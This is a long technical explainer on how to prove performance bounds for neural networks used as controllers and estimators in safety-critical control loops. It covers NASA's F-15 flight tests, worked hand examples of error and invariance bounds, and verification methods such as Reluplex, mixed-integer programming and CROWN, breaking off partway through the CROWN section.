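# Proving bounded performance of neural networks in safety-critical control

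## Neural networks inside control loops

A control system, such as a thermostat, autopilot or battery charger, steers a machine by measuring its behaviour and using the measurements to compute the next command. Work on neural networks for control began in the 1960s and picked up in the 1980s and 1990s, as Everett recounts in *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021). Faster hardware and better training methods have since revived it. In a safety-critical system, a failure can injure people or destroy the machine. Good average behaviour does not rule out such a failure, so someone has to show beforehand how large the network's error can become, or how far the machine can stray. A proof of bounded performance shows mathematically that such a quantity stays within a stated limit under stated conditions.

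### One cycle of the loop

The Mini Wheelbot, for example, is a robot 13 centimetres tall and weighing 0.69 kilograms that Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe built for experiments with learned control (*The Mini Wheelbot*, 2025). It balances on one wheel, spinning a second wheel at the top to push itself upright, and falls over without constant correction.

The plant is the robot, or the set of equations that models it. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will move. The Wheelbot's state has ten numbers: the body's three angles, their rates of change, and the angle and speed of each wheel. Its sensors are four motion chips, each with a gyroscope and an accelerometer, and two encoders on the wheels. No sensor measures the body's tilt directly, so an estimator computes it by combining the readings. A controller then turns the estimated state into a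 command, here two motor torques. The onboard computer sends commands to the motor electronics 1,000 times a second. The motors move the robot, and the sensors produce new readings for the next cycle.

In symbols, with x for the state, u for the command and t for the time step:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  u(t) = π(x̂(t))

Here f is the plant, π is the controller and x̂ is the estimate of x. If the estimate were perfect, the two equations would reduce to x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the closed loop. Real estimates are never perfect, however. On the Wheelbot, encoder readings can reach the software up to 10 milliseconds (ten command cycles) late, and the software has to extrapolate over the delay.

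### What a network computes, and what training optimises

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With L hidden layers the whole calculation is:

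h₀ = x,  hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, L,  N(x) = W_{L+1}h_L + b_{L+1}

The result is a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to follow by hand:

N(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

Its output is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then falls with slope −1, passing through 0 again at x = 2. Larger networks differ in the number of pieces and dimensions. The network that controls the Wheelbot has four layers of 100 units, some of which use a smooth curve instead of the ReLU.

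To train a network, an engineer collects samples, each an input xᵢ with the desired output yᵢ, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce an average error such as (1/n)·Σ‖N(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖². This formula measures error only at the sampled inputs. If the correct output is 0 everywhere and the only samples are at x = 0 and x = 2, the small network above has zero training error but is wrong by 1 at x = 1. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) state in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that accuracy on the training samples does not imply accuracy beyond them. Testing on fresh samples reveals some of these errors, but it also leaves gaps between samples, and these can be wide even when there are millions of samples. Hose and colleagues trained the Wheelbot's network on 3.5 million random states, and a regular grid of that many points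 in ten dimensions has fewer than five points along each axis.

To say anything about the space between samples one needs a limit on how fast the function can change. The Lipschitz constant supplies it. For a function g on a given domain, it is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of points x₁ and x₂ in the domain. The small network has L = 1, because its steepest slope is 1 in either direction. Between x = 0 and x = 2 no point lies further than 1 from a sample, so the error cannot exceed 1 there, and at x = 1 it reaches that value. When the correct function also varies, its own Lipschitz constant adds to the network's. A steep network therefore needs closely spaced samples before this argument gives a useful limit.

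### The places a network can take

Neural networks can compress the large lookup tables that some controllers use. The ACAS X family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems stores its advice in very large numeric tables, with entries for each combination of positions and speeds. Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to reproduce such a table and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000, enough to fit existing avionics. The training penalised errors asymmetrically to preserve the ranking of the possible advisories in each situation. Networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, later became a standard test problem for verification tools.

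A network can also replace a controller that is too slow. Model predictive control computes a command by solving an optimisation problem. It searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest predicted objective value, applies the first, and solves the problem again at the next step. Each optimisation for the Wheelbot's steering takes several hundred milliseconds on a desktop processor. The network that imitates the solutions runs in under 300 microseconds on the robot itself, and it gave this type of robot its first controlled driving along chosen headings. Hose and colleagues show this experimentally, without a proof, and leave the theoretical analysis of the controller to future work.

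Other networks estimate the state of the system being controlled. For example, no sensor directly measures the charge left in a battery, but an observer (an estimator with internal dynamics driven by measurements) can track it from current and voltage. A network can supply the observer's correction term or replace the whole observer. Networks can also estimate state from camera images, which are far larger inputs, such as an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline from a picture of the taxiway.

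The proof depends on where the network sits in the loop. A network used as the controller sends its errors directly to the motors or control surfaces. If the network is an estimator, its errors first pass through a controller, which may amplify or damp them. Even a correct controller can issue a bad command from a bad estimate.

### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

An open-loop property describes how the input and output of one network are related, considering that network alone, such as "for every state in this range, the commanded torque lies within 0.1 of the ideal torque". A closed-loop property describes how the plant, sensors, estimator and controller behave together over time, such as "from every starting tilt below 30 degrees, the robot returns to upright".

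An open-loop bound on a network's error does not by itself determine how far the closed loop can deviate from its target. Suppose a plant has a single state, an ideal controller halves that state at each step, and a network imitates the controller with an error e of at most 0.1. The loop is then x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + e(t), and the state ends up within 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 of the target whatever the sequence of errors. If the ideal controller instead removes only 2 percent of the state per step, the same network error allows a deviation of 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5, which is 25 times larger. Closed-loop bounds are also hard to compute because, as Everett describes, the network's output influences its next input, so any looseness in a bound on the output carries into the next step and compounds.

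A verifier is a program that takes a network or a loop, a domain and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds at every point in the domain. It usually returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as verified. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

The small network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose the claim is that N(x) never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 2. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2. The method is sound because every true output falls inside that range. But the upper bound is above 1.5, so the method returns "unknown" even though the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the method treats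 the units as independent, when in fact the first reaches 2 only where the second reaches 1. Exact methods for ReLU networks avoid this looseness, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and Everett notes that solution times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

By contrast, a single bad sample can disprove a claim, but no number of good samples can prove one. A test programme that reported "verified" after a million good runs would therefore be an unsound verifier.

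### Why requirements do not reach the weights

Approval of conventional aviation software depends on traceability. Developers write down what each function must do, link the program's behaviour to those requirements, and test that it meets each one, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. A rule such as "switch on the balancing controller when the tilt falls below 30 degrees" occupies an identifiable piece of code, which a reviewer can trace to its requirement and its test.

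In a neural network, engineers do not write separate lines of code to meet each requirement. The Wheelbot's controller contains more than ten thousand weights, and the training algorithm set them all together to reduce one average. A single weight may affect the output over much of the domain and has no separate purpose that engineers could specify in a requirement. Engineers can still usefully trace the training data, the training procedure and the code that multiplies the matrices, but this does not establish what the resulting function does at an input that nobody sampled. A requirement has to apply to the behaviour of the function as a whole, which is why a proved bound on that behaviour would be so useful.

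### NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System

Many of these difficulties appeared in flight two decades ago. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project put neural networks into a heavily modified F-15 fighter, aiming to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes the first version, which used a fixed network as a compact lookup table for aerodynamic derivatives. These express how forces and moments on the aircraft change with its angles and control surfaces. The network flew in 1999, and the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. The team realised only after the flights that it had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, when the aircraft had round ones, so a low training error did not ensure that the network's outputs were right for the aircraft.

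When the project resumed in 2001, the team left the mistake in place as an experiment. They added an algorithm that estimated the derivatives in flight and a second network that learned the corrections. In the summer of 2003, this second network flew with its output sent to recorders and the control room but not to the controller. The algorithm found an error of more than 50 percent in the derivative that relates pitching moment to angle of attack. In simulation, adding the corrections improved the predicted handling.

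In the second generation, the learning affected how the aircraft flew. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report the 2006 flights in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. Three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to a conventional controller's commands. Every 0.0125 seconds, a learning rule adjusted their weights in proportion to the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired response. Dead zones stopped the weights from reacting to small errors. A safety monitor allowed slow changes in the networks' output, limited the rate of fast ones, and disengaged the system if the output crossed fixed outer limits.

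The pilots then flew with simulated failures, including a left stabilator (one of the two moving tail surfaces that control pitch and roll) frozen in position. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that with the networks on, pitch response was generally better but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll. One of the two pilots rated side-to-side tracking 7 in two of the three stabilator cases, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The engineers traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch axis. According to their model of the aircraft, increasing another weight would have cured it, but the learning rule never increased that weight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

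Even the gains are hard to measure, because the pilots were adapting too. One pilot rated the same failure 6 on his first attempt and 3 on a later flight, both times with the networks off. Bomben and colleagues also concede that the system needed a lot of tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that it would cope with unforeseen failures. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes later enhancements to the system.

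Weights that change in flight also undermine any check completed on the ground, so NASA researchers built tools to monitor the networks during operation. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann computed an error bar around the network's output from its weights and training history. If the errors are normally distributed, the correct value should lie inside the bar with at least 95 percent probability. In simulations of the F-15, the bar stayed narrow in ordinary flight and widened when a control surface jammed. In a case close to the limit of stability, it became very wide and the network's output oscillated widely. Such a tool can warn that the network has become unreliable, but it does not limit the aircraft's motion. The correct value can also fall outside the bar. At 80 updates a second, a 5 percent chance of this averages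 four misses every second.

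## What a bounded-performance claim states

A claim about a whole control loop has to settle more than an error bar on a network's output, such as the one for NASA's F-15. Written out in full, it has this form:

The claim is that, for every initial state x(0) in D, every sequence of disturbances with values in W, and every plant f in M, |q(k)| ≤ b at every step k ≥ k₀.

Here D is the operating domain, and W is the set of disturbances, such as wind gusts or sensor noise. M is the model class, the set of plants that engineers assume includes the real one. The quantity q might be the estimator's error or the distance from the target, b is its limit, and k₀ is the step from which the limit applies. Some claims add "with probability at least 1 − δ" for a small number δ; without that phrase, the limit always holds.

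### A loop to work by hand

Take a plant with a single state and a target of zero:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

Left alone, any deviation from zero grows by 20 percent per step. The controller applies u(k) = −0.7x̂(k), where the estimate x̂(k) = x(k) + e(k) contains an error e(k) no larger than ε. Substituting the command into the plant gives

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7(x(k) + e(k)) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e(k)

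Each step halves the existing deviation and adds at most 0.7ε. Over many steps, the additions sum to at most 0.7ε·(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.4ε, which is the loop's ultimate bound. If the application can tolerate a deviation of up to 0.35, the estimator's error must satisfy ε ≤ 0.25. A better proof could not relax this limit, because an estimator that always reads 0.25 too low holds the state at a deviation of exactly 0.35.

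### What each part of the claim adds

An estimator trained on states between −1 and 1 may output anything when the state is 3. A claim without D would therefore be false for most networks and hard to prove for the rest. A larger D makes the claim more useful but harder to prove because, as Everett explains, the approximations that make verification tractable become looser as the input region grows. Even writing D down is difficult for an estimator that reads camera images.

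Leaving out W means assuming that nothing disturbs the plant. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.05 acts on the example loop at every step. The ultimate bound rises from 1.4ε to 1.4ε + 0.1, so an estimator with ε = 0.25 now allows a deviation of 0.45, and holding the state within 0.35 requires ε ≤ 0.178. The effect can be much larger. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a certified ultimate error of 0.112 for a learned observer on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two states. Allowing measurement noise of up to 0.033 raised the certified limit to 0.685, six times as large.

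Without M, the claim covers only an equation, which the real plant never matches exactly. If the growth factor in the example can be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.3, the controller may remove only 40 percent of a deviation per step, and the ultimate bound becomes 0.7ε/0.4 = 1.75ε. With the disturbance of 0.05 included, ε can be at most 0.128, about half the original allowance. At a growth factor of 1.7, the controller no longer shrinks deviations at all.

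Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, use a model class for a robot arm with one joint. Gravity pulls on the arm in proportion to the sine of its angle θ, which is awkward to analyse. They replace the difference θ − sin θ with any function that lies between 0 and 0.364θ, so the analysis covers every plant within those bounds, including the arm. The bounds are valid only for angles within a quarter turn either side of zero, so the choice of model class M also fixes part of D.

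A bounded-performance claim must give a number for the limit b. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) argues that a network imitating model predictive control must have a largest approximation error, because both the network's commands and the original controller's stay bounded on a closed and bounded domain. That is correct, but it is equally true of a network that imitates the controller badly, and it doesn't show whether the largest error is 0.01 or 100. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) derives a worst-case error from the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers, which gives a number once someone supplies those constants.

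A numerical bound also needs a proof. In the robot-arm analysis, Zenati and colleagues take the network's error to be at most 0.2 because a plot of the error stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The plot only connects sampled points, which doesn't prove that the error stays within those limits elsewhere, so the final result is only as reliable as the bound read from the plot.

A claim that includes a probability must also state what is random. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) bounds an estimator's error at all observations simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that this bound fails at even one observation is therefore at most δ, whereas the F-15's error bar had a separate chance of being wrong at every update.

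### What the limit applies to

Even with D, W and M fixed, the term "performance bound" can refer to different provable claims about the same network. The table gives an example of each common claim for the loop above, with ε = 0.25.

| Claim | In the example loop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator-error bound | The estimate lies within 0.25 of x for every x in [−1, 1] | How strongly the controller reacts to the error |
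| Distance from a reference controller | The command lies within 0.175 of −0.7x for every x in [−1, 1] | Whether the reference controller is any good |
| Safety bound | The state stays in [−1, 1] at every step | Whether the state approaches the target |
| Stability claim | With an exact estimate, the state tends to 0 | How far it swings on the way |

An estimator-error bound applies only to sensing. The Van der Pol result is one such bound, since the oscillator runs without a controller. Berin-Costain and colleagues leave controlled systems to future work.

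When a network imitates a slower, trusted controller, a claim can bound how far the network's commands differ from that reference controller's. Alsmeier and colleagues require the two commands to differ by at most ε at every state in the domain, and treat the difference as a disturbance acting on the plant. If L is the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to its command, the disturbance is at most Lε. The remaining step is to show that the reference controller tolerates a disturbance of that size. For linear plants, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) gives a threshold for the worst-case difference below which the loop is input-to-state stable, meaning that the deviation settles within a limit that shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) computes the worst-case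 difference by optimisation and compares it with a similar threshold.

Zenati and colleagues compare whole loops instead. Zenati and Aouf (2026) have since published a journal version under the same title. The method, Keep-Close, runs the uncertain plant with the network alongside an ideal loop and bounds the difference between their outputs. For the robot arm, the bound is 5.669 percent of the two outputs' combined size. The largest values in two simulated runs were about 4.5 and 5.1 percent, so the bound is fairly tight, at least for this small system. It covers only closeness to the ideal loop, so someone must show separately that the ideal loop controls the arm safely.

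*Closing the Loop* (2026) specifies a safety problem by a set of initial states, a set of admissible perturbations, a number of time steps, a goal set and, for each step, a set of unsafe states. The unsafe states may change from step to step, so the specification can describe a moving obstacle. A safety claim of this form covers only the stated number of steps.

### Early errors and lasting errors

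An ultimate bound applies only after the effects of the starting conditions have died away. Before that, the example loop obeys

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ·|x(0)| + 1.4ε·(1 − 0.5ᵏ)

With x(0) = 1 and ε = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.675 after one step, 0.37 after five and 0.351 after ten. A specification of |x| ≤ 0.35 from the first step fails here, although the ultimate bound is exactly 0.35.

Learned observers have the same two phases. An observer begins with a guess, and the formula that Berin-Costain and colleagues derive contains an exponentially decaying term for the initial error and a constant term for the networks' imperfections. Their certified figures of 0.112 and 0.685 come from the constant term, so a controller that acts on the observer's output in the first moments may receive errors far larger than those figures. If the estimate in the example loop is off by 1 at the start, the state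 can jump from 1 to 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 in one step and leave the domain before the ultimate bound applies.

Measures that add up error over time can also hide a brief excursion. The 5.669 percent for the robot arm comes from comparing squared outputs integrated over the whole run, and a short spike, even a large one, adds little to an integral. Zenati and colleagues also derive a condition that limits the peak, but the software they used could compute only the integral version.

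### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose the estimator in the example loop is exact everywhere on [−1, 1] except between 0.75 and 0.85, where it reads 0.571 too low. The faulty stretch covers 5 percent of the domain, so the mean absolute error is only 0.05 × 0.571, or about 0.029. Using this mean as the error in the formula for the ultimate bound would give a final deviation of 0.04.

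If the loop starts at x = 0.8, the estimator outputs 0.229 and the controller applies a command of −0.7 × 0.229 = −0.16. Without this command, the plant would move from 0.8 to 0.96. The command brings it back to 0.80, so the state stays there at every later step. This false equilibrium is twenty times further from the target than the average error suggested. It is also stable, because from any start between 0.75 and 0.85, the state stays in that interval and its distance from the equilibrium halves at every step. The worst-case error correctly predicts this equilibrium, since 1.4 × 0.571 = 0.8.

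The first step from every other starting point in the domain halves the state to 0.5 or less, and the state then tends to zero as intended. Twenty test runs from random starting points would have a 36 percent chance of missing the fault. A few hundred runs would almost certainly find it, but this plant has only one dimension. In ten dimensions, a faulty box that covers 5 percent of each axis fills about one part in ten trillion of the domain.

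The example is contrived in one respect, because a continuous network cannot jump from exact to badly wrong. But it can change steeply, and steep ramps on either side of 0.8 leave the false equilibrium in place. A proof that the error has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 would rule out such a narrow fault, because the error would then need a distance of 0.571 on each side to build up.

It is hard to bound the worst error using statistics of past errors. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) note that the bootstrap, which resamples existing data to judge uncertainty, typically gives no consistent estimate of a maximum, and that some other statistical measures of risk need billions of samples to guarantee 99.999 percent reliability. Berin-Costain and colleagues similarly object that guarantees from learning theory in earlier work on learned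 observers typically bound the expected error but not the worst error on the domain.

Choosing which inputs to average over is a separate difficulty, because the network's own commands determine which states it encounters next. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) considers a linear plant whose deviations double at every step in two directions unless the controller cancels them. An uncorrected deviation of 0.001 in one of those directions exceeds 1 after ten steps. The paper shows that, without a stability requirement on the learned controller or further assumptions, fitting an expert's commands cannot guarantee an error that grows more slowly than exponentially with time.

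*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can compound even when the plant is stable. The paper constructs a family of smooth plants on which the effects of any disturbance decay exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. For any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on the expert's runs, the error in operation can still exceed the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

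The proof uses two plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but destabilises the other. The training data do not reveal which plant is real. A controller that imitates well destabilises one of the plants. A controller that did nothing would be safe on both, but it would imitate neither expert. In the accompanying simulation, sending no command eventually gave smaller errors than every learned controller.

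This theorem concerns the worst member of a family. Exponential growth need not occur if the expert's data cover the states widely enough, and controllers that commit to several commands at a time did better in simulation. The theorem also assumes that the learner does not know the plant's equations, whereas someone proving a bound on a control loop normally knows them, at least up to the model class M. The theorem therefore does not prevent such a proof, but it does rule out treating a low error on training data as a closed-loop bound.

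### Keeping the state where the bound holds

The derivation of 1.4ε used the worst-case error bound |e(k)| ≤ ε at every step. If a verifier has proved that bound only on D = [−1, 1], the derivation also assumes that the state never leaves D. This is circular, because the only reason to expect the state to stay in D is that the error is small, and the error bound has been proved only inside D.

With ε = 0.8, the state can move from 1 to 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.06, which is outside D, where no limit on the error applies. If the network outputs 0 outside D, the controller stops acting, and the deviation grows by 20 percent per step and exceeds 6 after ten steps.

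One way to break the circle is to prove that D is invariant, meaning that a state inside D always has its successor inside D. Suppose |x(k)| ≤ 1. The error bound then applies at step k, and

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5·1 + 0.7ε

The right-hand side is at most 1 when ε ≤ 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714. The state is then still in D at step k+1, so the error bound applies again and the argument repeats for every later step. The proof needs only a starting point in D and an inequality that covers one step. For plants with several states, engineers often define D by a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system moves.

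Proving invariance alone establishes little about performance. The estimator with the false equilibrium has a worst-case error of 0.571, below 0.714, so the loop stays within the safety bound [−1, 1] forever. But it violates the limit of 0.35, which requires ε ≤ 0.25.

Dean and colleagues give a more general argument in which the error may grow with distance from the training data. Near a training point, the error is at most R + S·d, where R is the error at the training point, d is the distance from it and S is a limit on how fast the error changes. If nothing else pushes the state away from the training data, a controller with gain G from estimation error to state keeps it within G times the largest error of that data. Together, these bounds imply that the error never exceeds R/(1 − S·G), provided that S·G is below 1 and the resulting distance stays within the region where S is valid.

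The example loop has G = 1.4. With a training point at zero, R = 0.05 and S = 0.3, the error stays below 0.05/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.086 and the state ends up within 0.12 of the target. If S reaches 0.714, the product S·G is 1 and no guarantee is possible, because an estimator that underestimates every state x by 0.714x exactly cancels the controller's effect and the state never shrinks. Dean and colleagues likewise construct cases with several states in which their condition is necessary.

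The idea was tested in simulation, including a driving simulator where the estimator worked from dashboard images. Controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data. Standard optimal controllers, designed as if the estimator were an ordinary noisy sensor, drove the vehicle away from the data, and the control loop failed. These runs illustrate the mechanism well but are not a proof for the simulator, because S was estimated from samples and a smoothness assumption covered the gaps between them.

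Alsmeier and colleagues work in the opposite order. They choose ε first, design the reference controller to tolerate it, and only then train a network to meet it. The set of states from which the controller's optimisation problem has a solution is then invariant under every disturbance up to Lε. They ensure this by shrinking the limits on the predicted state by a margin that grows with each predicted step. For a plant that amplifies deviations by 1.2 per step, with L = 1, their formula gives a margin of about 26ε at the tenth step, whereas a controller that halves deviations would need only 2ε. If the state is limited to [−1, 1], the 26ε margin leaves no room unless ε is below 0.039. They acknowledge that in extreme cases this growth can leave the optimisation without a solution.

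An invariant set can also be enlarged in steps. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) begins with a small region already shown to be safe, then verifies conditions on a surrounding layer that ensure the two together are invariant. It then uses a trained network to propose a larger region and verifies that proposal too. The network's training needs no guarantee, because the verification applies to any proposed function.

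For some plants, the invariant set follows from the dynamics. Berin-Costain and colleagues use this in their other test system, the reverse Duffing oscillator, which conserves energy, so a state that starts below a given energy level stays below it. Zenati and colleagues have no such conservation law to use for the robot arm. Their error limits hold only for angles within a quarter turn of zero, and a bound on an integral over time cannot by itself show that the arm stays within that range.

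## Bounding the output of one network

The example loop stays within its limit of 0.35 only if the estimator's error is at most 0.25 at every state in [−1, 1]. To prove that a trained network N meets this condition, one must find the largest value of |N(x) − x| on that interval or prove an upper bound on it. Such an error bound is an open-loop property, and most closed-loop proofs need a similar one.

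### Why a grid of tests runs out

With a known Lipschitz constant, a grid of tests can prove a bound, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose that every input lies between 0 and 1, and that the error has a Lipschitz constant of 10 when distance means the largest difference in any one input. A test determines the error to within 0.1 at every point no more than 0.01 away along each axis. Each test covers a cube of width 0.02, so 50 tests per axis cover the whole domain. The largest error found, plus 0.1, is a proved bound.

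With two inputs this takes 2,500 tests. Five inputs take 312.5 million, which a computer that evaluates the network a billion times a second would finish in a third of a second. Ten inputs, the number of states of the Mini Wheelbot, would take the same computer three years. Twelve inputs need about 2.4 × 10²⁰ tests, which would take 7,700 years. No arrangement of the points needs fewer tests, because with n inputs each test covers a volume of 0.02ⁿ and the domain has a volume of 1.

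The Lipschitz constant itself also needs a proof. One simple method multiplies the largest amplification of each layer, which is sound but often much too high. Take the network

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The network outputs x exactly, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but multiplying the layers' slope bounds gives 2. Overestimating the slope by a factor of two doubles the number of test points per axis, so a network with five inputs needs 32 times as many tests, and one with twelve needs 4,096 times as many.

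The tool SobolBox gives an idea of what happens without a Lipschitz constant. It evaluates a network at evenly spread points, refines the highest and lowest outputs by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give its results on 1,080 properties of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. Under a rule that accepted counterexamples up to a rounding tolerance of one millionth, 403 of its answers were wrong. Under a stricter rule the number was 21, which is still too many for a proof. (Sampling can support weaker claims that hold with a stated probability.)

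### Why no known exact method is always fast

A verifier has to decide whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Sälzer and Lange (2021) later repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

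The checking half of the proof starts with a given pattern of which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero). The network is linear on the region of inputs that produce this pattern, so linear programming can quickly determine whether any input in that region leads to a forbidden output.

The other half is to translate a known hard problem into a network. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause has the form "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. The following construction has the same number of each.

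Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, the second output, y₂, adds up the terms max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), each of which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

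This result concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which had up to 100 variables and a time limit of about 100 seconds each. The result also doesn't rule out a sound method that is fast on every network, if the method may sometimes return "unknown". But it gives no reason to think that hard cases are rare among the networks engineers train.

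### Exact encodings

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. To prove a property, one gives the solver constraints that describe a violation of it. If they have no solution, the property holds.

Suppose the claim is that N(x) − x stays below 0.25 on [−1, 1]. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). A violation is an x in the interval with a − b − x ≥ 0.25. Reluplex first sets aside the two ReLU equations and solves the remaining linear constraints with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It might find x = 0, a = 0.25 and b = 0. But a should equal ReLU(0) = 0, so Reluplex then tries to repair the mismatch, for example by moving x to 0.25. That change violates the linear constraint, so Reluplex has to make another repair.

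When repairs do not produce an answer, the solver splits on a unit and treats its two states separately. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so a − b − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so a − b − x is again 0. Neither case reaches 0.25, so there is no violation. In larger networks, many units never need a split, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to convolutional networks, attributes the method's practical efficiency to this. Katz and colleagues applied the method to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which were ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could analyse.

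Mixed-integer programming takes a similar approach but maximises the error directly. Consider one unit y = ReLU(z) whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0. A new variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·δ,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

These constraints force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. A network with 300 undecided units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to enumerate, so the solver has to eliminate most of them in large groups. To do this, it lets δ take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and gives an upper limit on the true maximum. If that limit is low enough, every combination in the group is safe.

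A unit whose input is never negative, or never positive, needs no δ, so good bounds on the units' inputs make the exact problem much smaller. Li and colleagues argue that exact encodings scale poorly mainly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs), and that mixed-integer programming is also limited to particular structures, such as fairly shallow ReLU networks.

### Bounds from intervals and lines

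Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest version bounds each unit separately with an interval, as in the earlier example. On [−1, 1], both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method places N(x) − x = a − b − x between −2 and 2, although the true value is always 0.

Linear relaxation preserves much of the dependence between the units by using straight lines in x as bounds. For z in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Hence a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ −αx, so

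N(x) − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 0.5 + (α − 0.5)·x

If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can reach 1. If α is 0.5, the term in x vanishes and the bound is 0.5. The lower bounds are the same with the sign reversed.

These differences matter in the example loop, whose state provably stays in [−1, 1] if the estimator's error is at most 0.714. An error bound of 1 is too loose to prove safety, but a bound of 0.5 is enough to prove that the loop is safe forever. The bound of 0.5 is not yet enough to prove the tighter limit of 0.35, even though this estimator has no error.

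The CROWN algorithm applies the same idea to networks with many layers. To find a lower bound on the output, it starts with the last layer's weights and replaces each unit by a line, using the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer back to the inputs. The result is a linear function p·x + q that lies below the network's output on the whole input box. The minimum of this function can be found without a search by setting each input to its lower end if its coefficient in p is positive and to its upper end if it is negative.

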